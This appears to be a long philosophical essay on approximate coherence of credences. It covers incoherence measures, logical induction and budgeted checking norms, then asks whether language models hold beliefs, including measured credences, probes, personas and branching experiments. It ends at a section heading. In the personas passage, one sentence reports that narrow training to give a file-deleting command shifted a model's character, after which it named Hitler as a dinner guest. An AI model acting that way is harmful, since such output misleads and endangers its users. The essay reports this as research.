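In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but the specification is useful because rounder parts work better. To defend coherence in this way, we need a measure of how far credences are from coherence and a reason to think that credences closer to it are better.

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel measure the distance to the nearest coherent credences. With the Brier score, the measure is

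*I*(*p*) = min over coherent *q* of Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)².

The nearest coherent pair for the reversed conjunctions, as for the two bridge tickets, is 0.425 and 0.425, so *I* = 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

This number is also the largest improvement in accuracy that the person could guarantee by changing their credences. To see why moving to the nearest coherent credences guarantees at least that much, treat each set of credences as a point in space. The coherent points form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are the possible combinations of truth values. If *q* is the point of the shape nearest to *p*, and *w* is any corner, the angle at *q* between *p* and *w* is at least a right angle. Otherwise, a small move from *q* towards *w* would stay inside the shape and get closer to *p*. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

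|*p* − *w*|² ≥ |*p* − *q*|² + |*q* − *w*|².

The left side is the Brier penalty for *p* if *w* is the truth, and the last term is the penalty for *q*. So the penalty falls by at least *I*(*p*), whatever is true.

A person who can't become fully coherent can still become more accurate by reducing their incoherence. De Bona and Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. Under the Brier score, any step along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences improves it. Suppose someone gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on each for 40 cents in total and is certain to collect $1, a profit of 60 cents, or 30 cents per ticket. As both credences rise together to 0.5, this sure profit shrinks steadily to zero, and the Brier penalty falls from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin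 lands.

The guarantee holds only along that path. One person can be less incoherent than another but also less accurate.

The nearest coherent credences can also be the wrong ones to adopt. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, supposes that the person with credences of 0.2 and 0.2 knows that the coin's chance of heads is 0.2. They have to choose between two gambles:

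| | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Risky gamble | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Anyone who uses a credence in heads below 1/3 will pick the risky gamble, which is better on average. If they move their credences in heads and tails towards 0.5 each, their credence in heads passes 1/3 and they switch to the worse gamble. Their credence in tails never passes 2/3, so using it wouldn't lead them to the better gamble either. The right repair is to keep the credence in heads unchanged and raise the credence in tails to 0.8.

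Konek concludes that protection against Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, and proposes using scoring rules instead. If the scoring rules for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, at least one way of becoming coherent is guaranteed to improve both. Staffel offers the theory for evaluating credences, not as general advice on changing them, so Konek's example is mainly a warning against using the theory as advice.

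### Finding the nearest coherent credences

Finding the nearest coherent credences is easy for a few simple claims. For example, if someone's credences in a claim and its negation add up to less than 1, adding half the shortfall to each gives the nearest coherent pair under squared distance.

If a model gives several credences in the same claim, the nearest coherent credence depends on how distance is measured. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider two measures based on the logarithmic score. One gives the ordinary average, as squared distance does, and the other gives the geometric mean of the odds. Gemini's answers of 3% and 10% would become 6.5% by the average and about 5.5% by the geometric mean. Each measure gives a single nearest answer, but coherence doesn't determine which measure to use.

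With related claims, we need to know the shape of the coherent region. Take "it will be warm", "it will be rainy" and "it will be warm and rainy". Four combinations of truth values are possible, (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and Hess and Levine describe the coherent credences as the tetrahedron with those corners. One of its faces corresponds to the rule

P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1.

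Credences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 break this rule by 0.20. The shortest move that satisfies it is perpendicular to the face, so it changes each credence by the same amount, lowering the first two and raising the last by about 0.067. This gives about 0.733, 0.633 and 0.367, which also satisfy the other rules.

There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of truth values for *n* logically independent claims, and a list of compound formulas built from them can have a very complicated coherent region. Finding the nearest coherent credence can be intractable even for a single formula. Suppose someone gives a formula F a credence of 0.5. This is already coherent if F is satisfiable but not a tautology, but if F is a contradiction, the nearest coherent credence is 0. A method that always found the nearest coherent credence in polynomial time could therefore be used to decide satisfiability in polynomial time,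 which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

The nearest coherent credence in "1,022,117 is prime" is 0, but a person can know this only if they already know that the number isn't prime. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the coherent credence is above or below 0.32.

Approximate coherence does no better here as a way to rank reasoners, because it ranks the more careful reasoner lower. Someone who has tested four divisors and gives 0.32 is further from coherence than someone who has tested none and gives 0.07.

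In a similar example from Smithies, someone must judge 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems that are too complicated to tell apart. It is reasonable to give each a credence of 0.5, for a total Brier penalty of 25. Another person who guesses 0 or 1 each time and happens to get 80 right has a penalty of only 20. Their credences are closer to the only coherent ones, but luck did not make their guesses more reasonable. Smithies concludes that approximating ideal rationality means reasoning in a better way, not having credences nearer to the ideal ones. That seems right for hard logical questions, but closeness is still a sensible measure for the reversed conjunction, where seeing the match takes almost no work.

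### Luck and new evidence

Babic raises an objection about learning in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*. If one person is less incoherent than another, and both respond properly to the same evidence, the comparison between them shouldn't depend on how a coin lands, but Babic describes a case in which it does.

Two people, Ada and Ben, each spread credence over the possible values of *θ*, a coin's chance of landing tails. Coherence requires the total to be 1. Ada's credence at each value is 1/(1 − *θ*), which grows so fast near *θ* = 1 that the total is infinite. Ben's is 1/√(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), which totals π. They toss the coin once and multiply their credences by *θ* if it lands tails, or by 1 − *θ* if it lands heads.

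| | Ada's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

If the coin lands heads, Ada becomes perfectly coherent, because her credence becomes 1 at every value of *θ*. So although Ben starts out less incoherent than Ada, a single toss can leave him more incoherent than she is.

The result depends heavily on how Ada and Ben update. Bayesians usually divide every credence by the new total, which makes the total 1. Babic leaves out this step because it would erase the incoherence that the theory is supposed to measure. But without it, even a coherent person becomes incoherent. Someone who starts with a credence of 1 at every value of *θ* ends up with a total of 0.5 after either result. Another rule would rescale Ben's credences to their original total of 3.14, which preserves his incoherence. If everyone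 kept their original total in this way, no toss could reverse the order of two people with finite totals, at least on the measure of distance that Babic uses for illustration.

Babic defends infinite totals like Ada's because statisticians often use such starting points when they have little information. Still, the example bears more on the lack of an agreed way for incoherent people to learn than on whether less incoherence is better. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) acknowledge that the standard rule isn't defined for incoherent starting credences. They extend a betting argument for that rule to find a property that updating plans should have whatever the starting credences are.

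### Logical truths as things to learn

Another approach is to weaken the axioms. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical necessity in the axioms with what the person knows. A claim gets a credence of 1 if the person knows it is true, and the credence that one of two claims is true is the sum of their credences if the person knows that the claims exclude each other. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they haven't put the two together.

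On this proposal, equivalent claims must have the same credence only if the person knows that they are equivalent. Almost anyone who understands "and" knows that the reversed conjunctions are equivalent, but someone who has stopped checking divisors at 7 doesn't know that "1,022,117 is prime" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5". A bookmaker could still make a Dutch book against the person whose credence that the number is prime is 0.32, but only by working out something that the person hasn't.

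In 1983 Daniel Garber developed the idea to solve a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and took this as strong support for the theory. But he was already certain of the astronomical fact, and learning something to which you already give a credence of 1 changes nothing. He had instead learned that the theory implies the fact.

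Garber represents "the theory implies the fact" by a new letter, L, which can have any credence between 0 and 1. If T is the theory and F is the fact, the only special rule for L is

P(T and L and F) = P(T and L),

so anyone who accepts the theory and the implication also accepts the fact. Everything else works as in ordinary probability theory, and a person who discovers that L is true can update on it like any other evidence.

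The same method makes sense of testing divisors. Suppose someone knows that 1,022,117 is odd, has a credence of 0.145 that it is prime, and has a credence of 2/3 that 3 doesn't divide it. They also know that a large prime isn't divisible by 3. When they find that 3 doesn't divide the number, their credence that it is prime should become

0.145 / (2/3) ≈ 0.22.

So the steps that took the credence further from 0 were correct applications of Bayes' rule, given what the person knew at each stage.

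Garber's version is still too demanding because it requires full coherence for "and", "or" and "not". By the satisfiability proof, no fast, open-minded reasoner can meet that requirement if P ≠ NP. It is also too permissive. Because it treats mathematical claims as single letters, its axioms allow someone to give 0.99 to "1,022,117 is even". They also allow the discovery of L to make Einstein less confident in his theory. Hacking's version avoids the excessive demand but is just as permissive. Neither version specifies which credences are reasonable before the logical facts are known.

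### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a criterion that a bounded reasoner can meet. They imagine a reasoner who runs a market in mathematical claims. A ticket on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. On each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price from 0 to 1 for each claim, and this price is its credence in the claim. A separate program searches for proofs and eventually publishes every theorem.

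A trader is a program that computes what to buy and sell on each day *n*, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its trades must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch suddenly from buying to selling at an exact price. We value its holdings in every way consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if, over all these valuations, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. A **logical inductor** is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

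The standard for a logical inductor is based on a Dutch book argument in which the bookmaker has limited ability. Coherence protects against every possible set of bets, but a logical inductor only has to be protected against bets that an efficient program could find, and it may lose a finite amount while it learns.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can do this. On day *n*, it works as follows:

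1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list of all of them.
2. It gives the traders budgets and scales back any trade that could lose more than a trader has.
3. It adds up their trades, with smaller weights for traders further down the list, to form one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whatever is true.

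The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of each claim the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each claim it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade a claim, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, and none of these can make a profit. The program only has to find prices close enough to them.

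The combined trader's total gain can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If one trader could gain without limit, the combined trader would too, because the budgets limit what all the others can lose. So no trader can exploit the market.

We can prove many of a logical inductor's good properties by describing a trader that would profit if they failed. Suppose that each day brings a new conjunction, "A and B", and its reversal, "B and A", and that the reasoner keeps pricing one at 40 cents and the other at 45. A simple trader can buy the cheaper ticket, sell the more expensive one and keep 5 cents with no risk. If this happened on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can make errors of this size only finitely many times. The same holds for any sequence of equivalent pairs that an efficient program can generate, even when proving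 each equivalence takes much longer than a day.

The price of "1,022,117 is prime" may be 0.07 or 0.32 for a while, but it must approach 0 once the proof program has refuted the claim. A stricter requirement applies over a long series of numbers. Some traders use efficient primality tests, so the prices must eventually agree with the tests. Factoring may have no efficient method. Suppose each day's claim is that the smaller factor of a product of two primes ends in 3, and the products keep getting larger. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so if no efficient trader can find a better pattern, the price should approach 0.25. Prices of 0.25 for these claims violate the axioms, but they are sensible credences for someone who can't factor the numbers.

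In the limit, the prices are fully coherent, but the criterion guarantees almost nothing about any given day. A logical inductor would still be one if we set all its prices to 0.5 for the first million days, because the criterion allows any finite number of errors. No program can work out in general how many days must pass before the prices can be relied on. If one could, we could run the inductor for that long and use its prices to separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. The construction is also far too slow to use, because it simulates an ever longer list of traders and searches for prices by trial and error.

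Logical induction is good evidence that a computable reasoner can have orderly credences about mathematics without logical omniscience. But a forecaster who today gives 0.40 to "A and B" and 0.45 to "B and A" hasn't violated the logical induction criterion, so we need another norm to explain what is wrong with those credences.

### Recognition

The simplest norm for credences held on a given day is Hacking's, applied to invariance alone. It requires a reasoner to give two claims the same credence once the reasoner recognises that they are equivalent. Any reasoner can meet this for a single pair by changing one credence to match the other. A forecaster who can see that the two conjunctions match violates the norm by giving them different credences, but a credence of 0.32 for the unfactored number is consistent with it.

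This norm applies only after a reasoner recognises the danger, so it does not cover Kelly, who never recognised that she was in danger. It even gives an advantage to people who avoid thinking, because someone who never compares two claims can never breach it. A better norm should cover equivalences that a reasoner ought to have noticed.

### A budget for checking

We can specify what a reasoner should notice by listing the permitted steps and setting a budget for how many it can take. The norm then requires the same credence in any two claims that those steps can connect within the budget. A budget of one step is enough to require equal credence in a conjunction and its reversal. For the number, we might allow division by the primes in order. The norm then leaves the credence open with a budget of four divisions but requires it to be 0 with a budget of 169.

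Stated this way, the norm has the same problem as the rule about easy steps. However small the budget, chains of permitted matches make the norm require full invariance. As with that rule, one remedy is to require equal credences only for claims that share a standard form.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper suggested another way to avoid such chains in *A Dynamic Solution to the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2019). Their requirement concerns what a competent reasoner can infer, not what they already believe. If a conclusion is *n* easy steps from someone's beliefs, that person should be able to reach it in *n* steps of reasoning. More distant conclusions take more steps, so the requirement doesn't build up into a demand for logical omniscience. Kelly still fails to meet it, at least if she had time to think, because the conclusion she missed was one step away.

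Someone still has to choose the budget, and Carr argues that no choice of which limitations to hold fixed is privileged, because it depends on context and convention. For example, a person picking a large prime for an encryption key ought to run a test that would be a waste of time for someone who was merely curious. A verdict under this norm therefore means little without the budget and the list of steps. Stating them also makes the norm easy to test, because two people can agree on whether a reasoner met it even if they disagree about whether the budget was reasonable.

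### Readiness to repair

The last norm concerns what a reasoner does after a mistake comes to light. Cherniak (1981) argues in *Minimal Rationality* that a creature can count as an agent without being consistent or drawing every sound inference, but it must sometimes remove inconsistencies that arise and draw some of the inferences that are apparently useful to it. A creature that did neither wouldn't have beliefs in any useful sense.

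"Sometimes" is too weak a standard for good reasoning, since a single repair in a lifetime might satisfy it. Under a more demanding norm, a reasoner who is shown an inconsistency in a form they can check within their budget should remove it. The forecaster who sees 0.40 and 0.45 side by side should settle on one number. The person with a credence of 0.32 that 1,022,117 is prime should drop it to 0 when shown that 1009 × 1013 = 1,022,117. Finding those factors took 169 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication, so this norm covers equivalences that a reasoner with a modest budget would not find by searching.

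The norm leaves open which credence to change, so the reasoner has to go back to the evidence. For the coin with a known 0.2 chance of heads, the right repair was to change only the credence in tails. Splitting the difference is a fallback for when the evidence favours neither number.

A repair should also last. If the forecaster agrees on 0.425 but returns to 0.40 and 0.45 when next asked the two questions separately, they were only going along with the person who pointed out the problem.

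A reasoner who is merely agreeing can also seem to be repairing their beliefs, so a test needs false corrections as well as true ones. Suppose we tell someone that 1,022,117 isn't prime because it equals 1007 × 1015, when that product is 1,022,105. A reasoner who checks the multiplication will reject the argument and keep their credence that the number is prime. One who drops that credence to 0 has reached the right value, because the number is composite, but has done so by trusting a bad proof.

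## Whether language models have beliefs that coherence norms govern

A language model could satisfy every norm for bounded reasoners without being subject to any of them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call something *arational* if the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and *irrational* if they apply and it breaks them. A toaster is arational, even though it has no contradictory beliefs. An example of irrationality is a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. If Gemini is arational, its answers of 3% and 10% aren't a failure of reasoning, though they may still be a problem for anyone who needs a forecast.

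### How training could produce beliefs

Reliably answering that Paris is the capital of France isn't enough to show that a model knows it, which would require believing it. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow doesn't know anything. A believer needs internal states that represent the world, and those states have to be beliefs, not some other kind of representation. Hofweber and colleagues simply grant that models represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend that premise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that models satisfy key conditions from each of the main philosophical theories of representation.

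On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a representation is a belief if truth is its standard of correctness. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but a belief that you are is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen.

Pretraining, the first phase of training, only adjusts a model to predict the next token of existing text. The model's internal states serve their function if they improve these predictions. The model may build up a detailed picture of the world, but a false picture that predicted the text better would serve that function better. By this argument, nothing inside a model that has only been pretrained is a belief.

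The argument also removes the reason to demand coherence. Unlike people, who learn from a world without contradictions, a model learns from text whose writers contradict one another. Suppose people in the training text answer "yes" more often when asked whether a death toll will "reach four figures" than when asked whether there will be "at least 1,000 deaths". A pure text predictor should then give "yes" a higher probability after the first question, and it would be a mistake for it to treat the two questions alike.

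Later training can change the standard. Developers reward answers that people rate highly, and raters may favour truthful ones. If they do, the model's internal states acquire the function of producing true answers, and truth becomes part of their standard of correctness. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that connecting the model to a camera, or pretraining it on text that developers chose because it is true, could have the same effect. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough. Once truth is part of the standard, the accuracy argument for coherence applies to the model as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only pretraining are generally arational, while models trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent.

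Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they think is true. A bigger problem is that they infer what a model's states are from what its training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar inference by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, yet people track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a state's purpose matters, not just what it happens to do. But they would then have to explain how a process that rewards only reproduction gave human beliefs the purpose of being true. This dispute matters less for the chatbots people use, because their developers have trained them extensively after pretraining.

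Those chatbots, though, are subject to standards of both coherence and fidelity to their training text. If one gives contradictory answers, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have succeeded in learning from contradictory text. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose pretraining a model on text whose coherence the researchers control. A companion study did this, and the model's probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence in its training data. They read the result as largely favouring the view that rational norms have some effect on models. But a model that only imitated its data would show the same pattern, so the result does little to distinguish the effect of norms from imitation.

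### A credence made from "yes" and "no"

A norm about credences also requires that models have credences. Hofweber and colleagues define them with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Give the model the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could assent, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(*p*), and let ds(*p*) be the same total for dissent. The model's credence is then

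cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

This formula is again the token probability of assent, but here it defines credence instead of measuring it. It leaves out evasions and also remarks like "I am quite sure", because we may want to check whether the model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and we couldn't check that if those expressions helped determine the credence.

The definition doesn't require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues left this requirement out deliberately, because an irrational believer still has credences. If the formula gives a model a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, the mismatch counts against the model's rationality, not the definition.

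The same defence doesn't work for rewording. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.20 when asked whether a bridge will open "before July 1", but gives each 0.45 when asked whether it will open "by the end of June". The formula yields credences of 0.75 and 0.50. Unlike a claim and its negation, the two wordings seem to express the same claim, so "the model's credence in *p*" doesn't pick out a single number.

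Keeling and Street, who discuss the same formula, object that choosing one wording as the official one would be arbitrary. Models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and we have no reason to think that one question reveals the credence better than the other. Averaging the two bridge figures gives 0.625, but the average depends on which wordings we include, and we would need a reason to think that it tracks what the model believes.

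The simplest fix is to let the formula define a credence in a formulation. We can then keep both figures and ask whether a rational model would make them equal. This abandons the original aim of assigning probabilities to what sentences express, but it is enough for a norm of invariance.

Keeling and Street also object to ignoring hedges. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" a probability of 0.12. "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does, so leaving it out seems unprincipled. But including it would mean combining two scales, the probability of the word and the confidence it expresses, and there is no obvious way to do that.

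### Doubts about whether there is anything to measure

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They also think models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. A model that can navigate a simulated building might have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it might rely on statistical patterns in how people write about space. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but they could do that even if the activations encoded desires that happened to be stronger for true statements.

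Even if models have credences, the usual methods might fail to measure them. One method is to ask the same question 100 times and treat the share of "yes" answers as the credence. But that share depends on the temperature, a setting the user chooses, and changing the setting presumably doesn't change the model's credence. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "no" has 0.25 at a temperature of 1, "yes" rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.63 at a temperature of 2.

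Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the whole vocabulary. This removes the distortion but leaves open the more basic question of why the share of answers should match the credence. A person who is 60% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might name him every time they are asked.

### Four requirements for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look for beliefs in a model's internal representations, because these are far easier to inspect and edit than a brain. They propose four requirements, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

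The first is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, what researchers read from the representation should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. The second is coherence, which covers logical consistency and the axioms of probability. The same method should also work for compound sentences. If it gives a reading for "Paris is in France" and one for "Proust was a French author", it should give one for the two joined by "and". The third, uniformity, requires one method to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.

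The last requirement, use, is that the model's output must depend on the representation in the way that behaviour depends on belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the advice should get worse. If the advice stays the same, the representation probably wasn't guiding it.

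No single requirement is enough to show that a model has beliefs. On settled questions, what is true is usually also what most Westerners believe, so a representation of popular opinion could pass a test of accuracy. Popular opinion can also be fairly coherent, so it could pass a test of coherence too. Some probes that looked accurate failed when researchers added "not" to the sentences.

### Is invariance a test of the belief or the instrument?

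As part of coherence, Herrmann and Levinstein require that researchers extract the same belief from sentences with the same meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. They give three reasons. Standard theories of belief require it. A measurement should give the same result when someone takes it in a slightly different way. And if the readings for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" differed greatly, we wouldn't know what the model really believes.

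The first and last of these concern the model, but the second concerns the instrument. An engineer could make a probe's output barely change with the wording by averaging its readings over ten wordings of each sentence, without changing the model at all. An accurate instrument applied to the forecaster who gives the two bridge wordings 0.40 and 0.45 must report both numbers. One that always reported a single number would hide the incoherence we were looking for.

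So neither a good instrument nor a believer has to be invariant. No bounded reasoner with useful credences is fully invariant, and the bridge forecaster still has beliefs about the bridge. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the problem by making coherence a matter of degree. Invariance is then most useful as evidence. If readings agree across wordings that are easy to match, researchers have probably found something that represents the state of affairs and not just the sentence.

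If the readings disagree, the use requirement can help show why. Suppose a probe reads 0.30 for one wording of a claim and 0.60 for another. If the model also makes different decisions under the two wordings, and editing the representation changes those decisions, the inconsistency is in the model. If its decisions are the same, the probe is probably picking up something about the wording that the model doesn't use.

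### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Some philosophers think we don't need to look for an inner representation. *Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whose views *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents, hold that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that make sense as rational given them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a version of this view to ChatGPT, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Representationalists* set a stricter standard, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes as having a state that carries information, can cause behaviour, has content we can assess as true or false, and plays the right role in the system.

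Interpretationism needs some standard of rationality. In a blog post on whether models have beliefs, Wilder notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything, and that we can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs. We can rule out those explanations only by assuming that the system is at least somewhat rational. On this view, coherence is partly what makes something a believer. A slightly incoherent model has beliefs but is irrational. If we could infer nothing from a model's responses to one question about its responses to any other, there would be no beliefs to attribute and the model would be arational, though the difference between irrational and arational is a matter of degree.

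Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, places current models nearer the arational end. Soru argues that when a system stores knowledge as statistical associations between strings of text, its "credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions". For example, Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's name almost everywhere else, so a credence attached to the string can't stay right across languages. Soru proposes that AI systems instead attach probabilities to concepts with fixed identifiers. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments, but Soru says a pure language model would prove it wrong if the model's credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and the model combined them properly across everything they imply.

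### Sixteen questions and one number

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist idea with their cases about kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments, 500 from each domain. Nine models each gave 16 responses to a case. Three of the responses were judgments of probability: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

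Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, which should all have the same answer. One set for the kidney cases was:

| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Costs | Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

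Someone with a credence of *p* in the disease expects to gain 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points from the bet, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. The costs give the same cut-off.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They assumed that the stated probability varies randomly around *z*, and that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with *z* according to

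logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and β is positive. Each question has its own α and β, but these stay the same for every case. This restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behaviour in one number.

They estimated α and β for each question from one group of cases, then made predictions about other cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case or more flexible curves did not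 detectably improve the predictions.

The predictions also carried over to new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted curves to two of the three framings and could then predict decisions under the third. They could also predict decisions in a domain they had left out of the fitting. Accuracy stayed high for the best models but fell considerably for the others.

In the finding that a single stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models, performance means improvement over guessing, which would rank 50% of pairs correctly. For example, if all the other responses together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranked 87%, its share would be (87 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 37/40, or about 93%.

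The fitted curves also show framing effects. Each curve has a value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to decide either way, which should be 1/3 if the model follows the instruction in the table. In weaker models this value differed between framings, reflecting their reluctance to bet, but the differences were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a weaker model may have degrees of belief that it doesn't hold as probabilities, so it converts them into numbers and decisions differently for different questions.

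### What a sceptic can still maintain

These results do little to refute Soru, because Smolin and Wilder varied the task but hardly the description of the event. Every kidney question refers to "chronic kidney disease (CKD)". A model could consistently use one credence when it reads those words and a different one when it reads a paraphrase.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the inferred numbers obey the axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder never asked how likely it was that a patient did not have the disease, or how likely two events were to occur together. A model that would have given 0.6 to both the disease and its absence could still have fitted their formula well.

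A representationalist could add that all 16 responses start from the same description of the patient. If the model states higher probabilities for older patients and chooses to screen them more often, its probabilities and decisions will predict each other, whether or not any inner state represents how likely the disease is. An interpretationist would reply that to have a credence is just to respond to the same evidence in the same way across different tasks. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. Their tasks were also narrow, each with one yes-or-no unknown and one decision.

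But this kind of scepticism is compatible with most practical uses of the word "belief". For example, someone can learn a lot about what a strong model will recommend for a patient by asking it for a probability.

### Who the believer is

If a model gives the same claim a probability of 3% in one chat and 10% in another, the two answers are incoherent only if they belong to the same believer. One candidate is the model itself, meaning the fixed numerical weights that training produced. Another is the hardware running it, but successive turns of one chat may run on servers in different locations, and each server handles many chats at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes what he calls quasi-beliefs to virtual entities tied to threads of conversation.

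Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, on which the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it uses later. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude began the line, which ended in that word. The steps of a conversation are therefore connected by more than the written transcript. Jonathan Birch had argued that the transcript is almost all that connects them, so the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue against him.

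Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment bears on whether to attribute beliefs to a model's weights or to individual conversations, because about half of the variation in the answers to one case depended on which reasoning the model had written. In a second version, they collected all 16 responses after each piece of reasoning. Responses that followed one piece helped predict those that followed a different piece about the same case, so the conversations had a good deal in common. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of responses followed the same piece.

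It seems, then, that the weights give a model a tendency towards certain credences, and each conversation develops that tendency in its own way. If conversations are the believers, Gemini's two chats were like two forecasters who disagree, and neither was incoherent. The wording still matters, though, because we can criticise a person who was asked only once if they would have answered an equivalent question differently. Similarly, if chats that use one wording average 3% over many runs and chats that use the other average 10%, every chat starts with a tendency to give a credence that depends on the wording.

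The believer might also be a *persona*, a stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously because narrow training can shift a model's whole character. After researchers trained one model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it named Hitler as a dinner guest. Another study they describe found that a direction in the activations that encodes whether a claim is true depends on the persona. A probe may therefore detect what the current persona takes to be true rather than something the model believes under every persona. If so, Hofweber and colleagues' argument may apply to the assistant, whose answers developers train to be truthful, but not to a flat-earther the model plays on request.

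The branching method could be used to test invariance whichever of these is the believer. A researcher could have a model reason about the India–Pakistan conflict without mentioning either "1,000" or "four figures", copy the conversation, and then ask the question with a different one of these wordings in each copy. The two copies would share the same weights, reasoning and persona up to the question, and neither could repeat the other's answer. Any gap between their answers that remained after many repetitions would have to come from the wording.

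## How much current models' answers vary across equivalent questions, and what reduces it

Researchers usually measure a language model's coherence by asking it about several logically related claims in separate chats and checking whether the answers are consistent, rather than by comparing its answers to two wordings of one claim. The two kinds of test overlap, because a model that gives an event a probability of 0.30 and its complement 0.60 has in effect given the event both 0.30 and 0.40.

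### Earlier measurements

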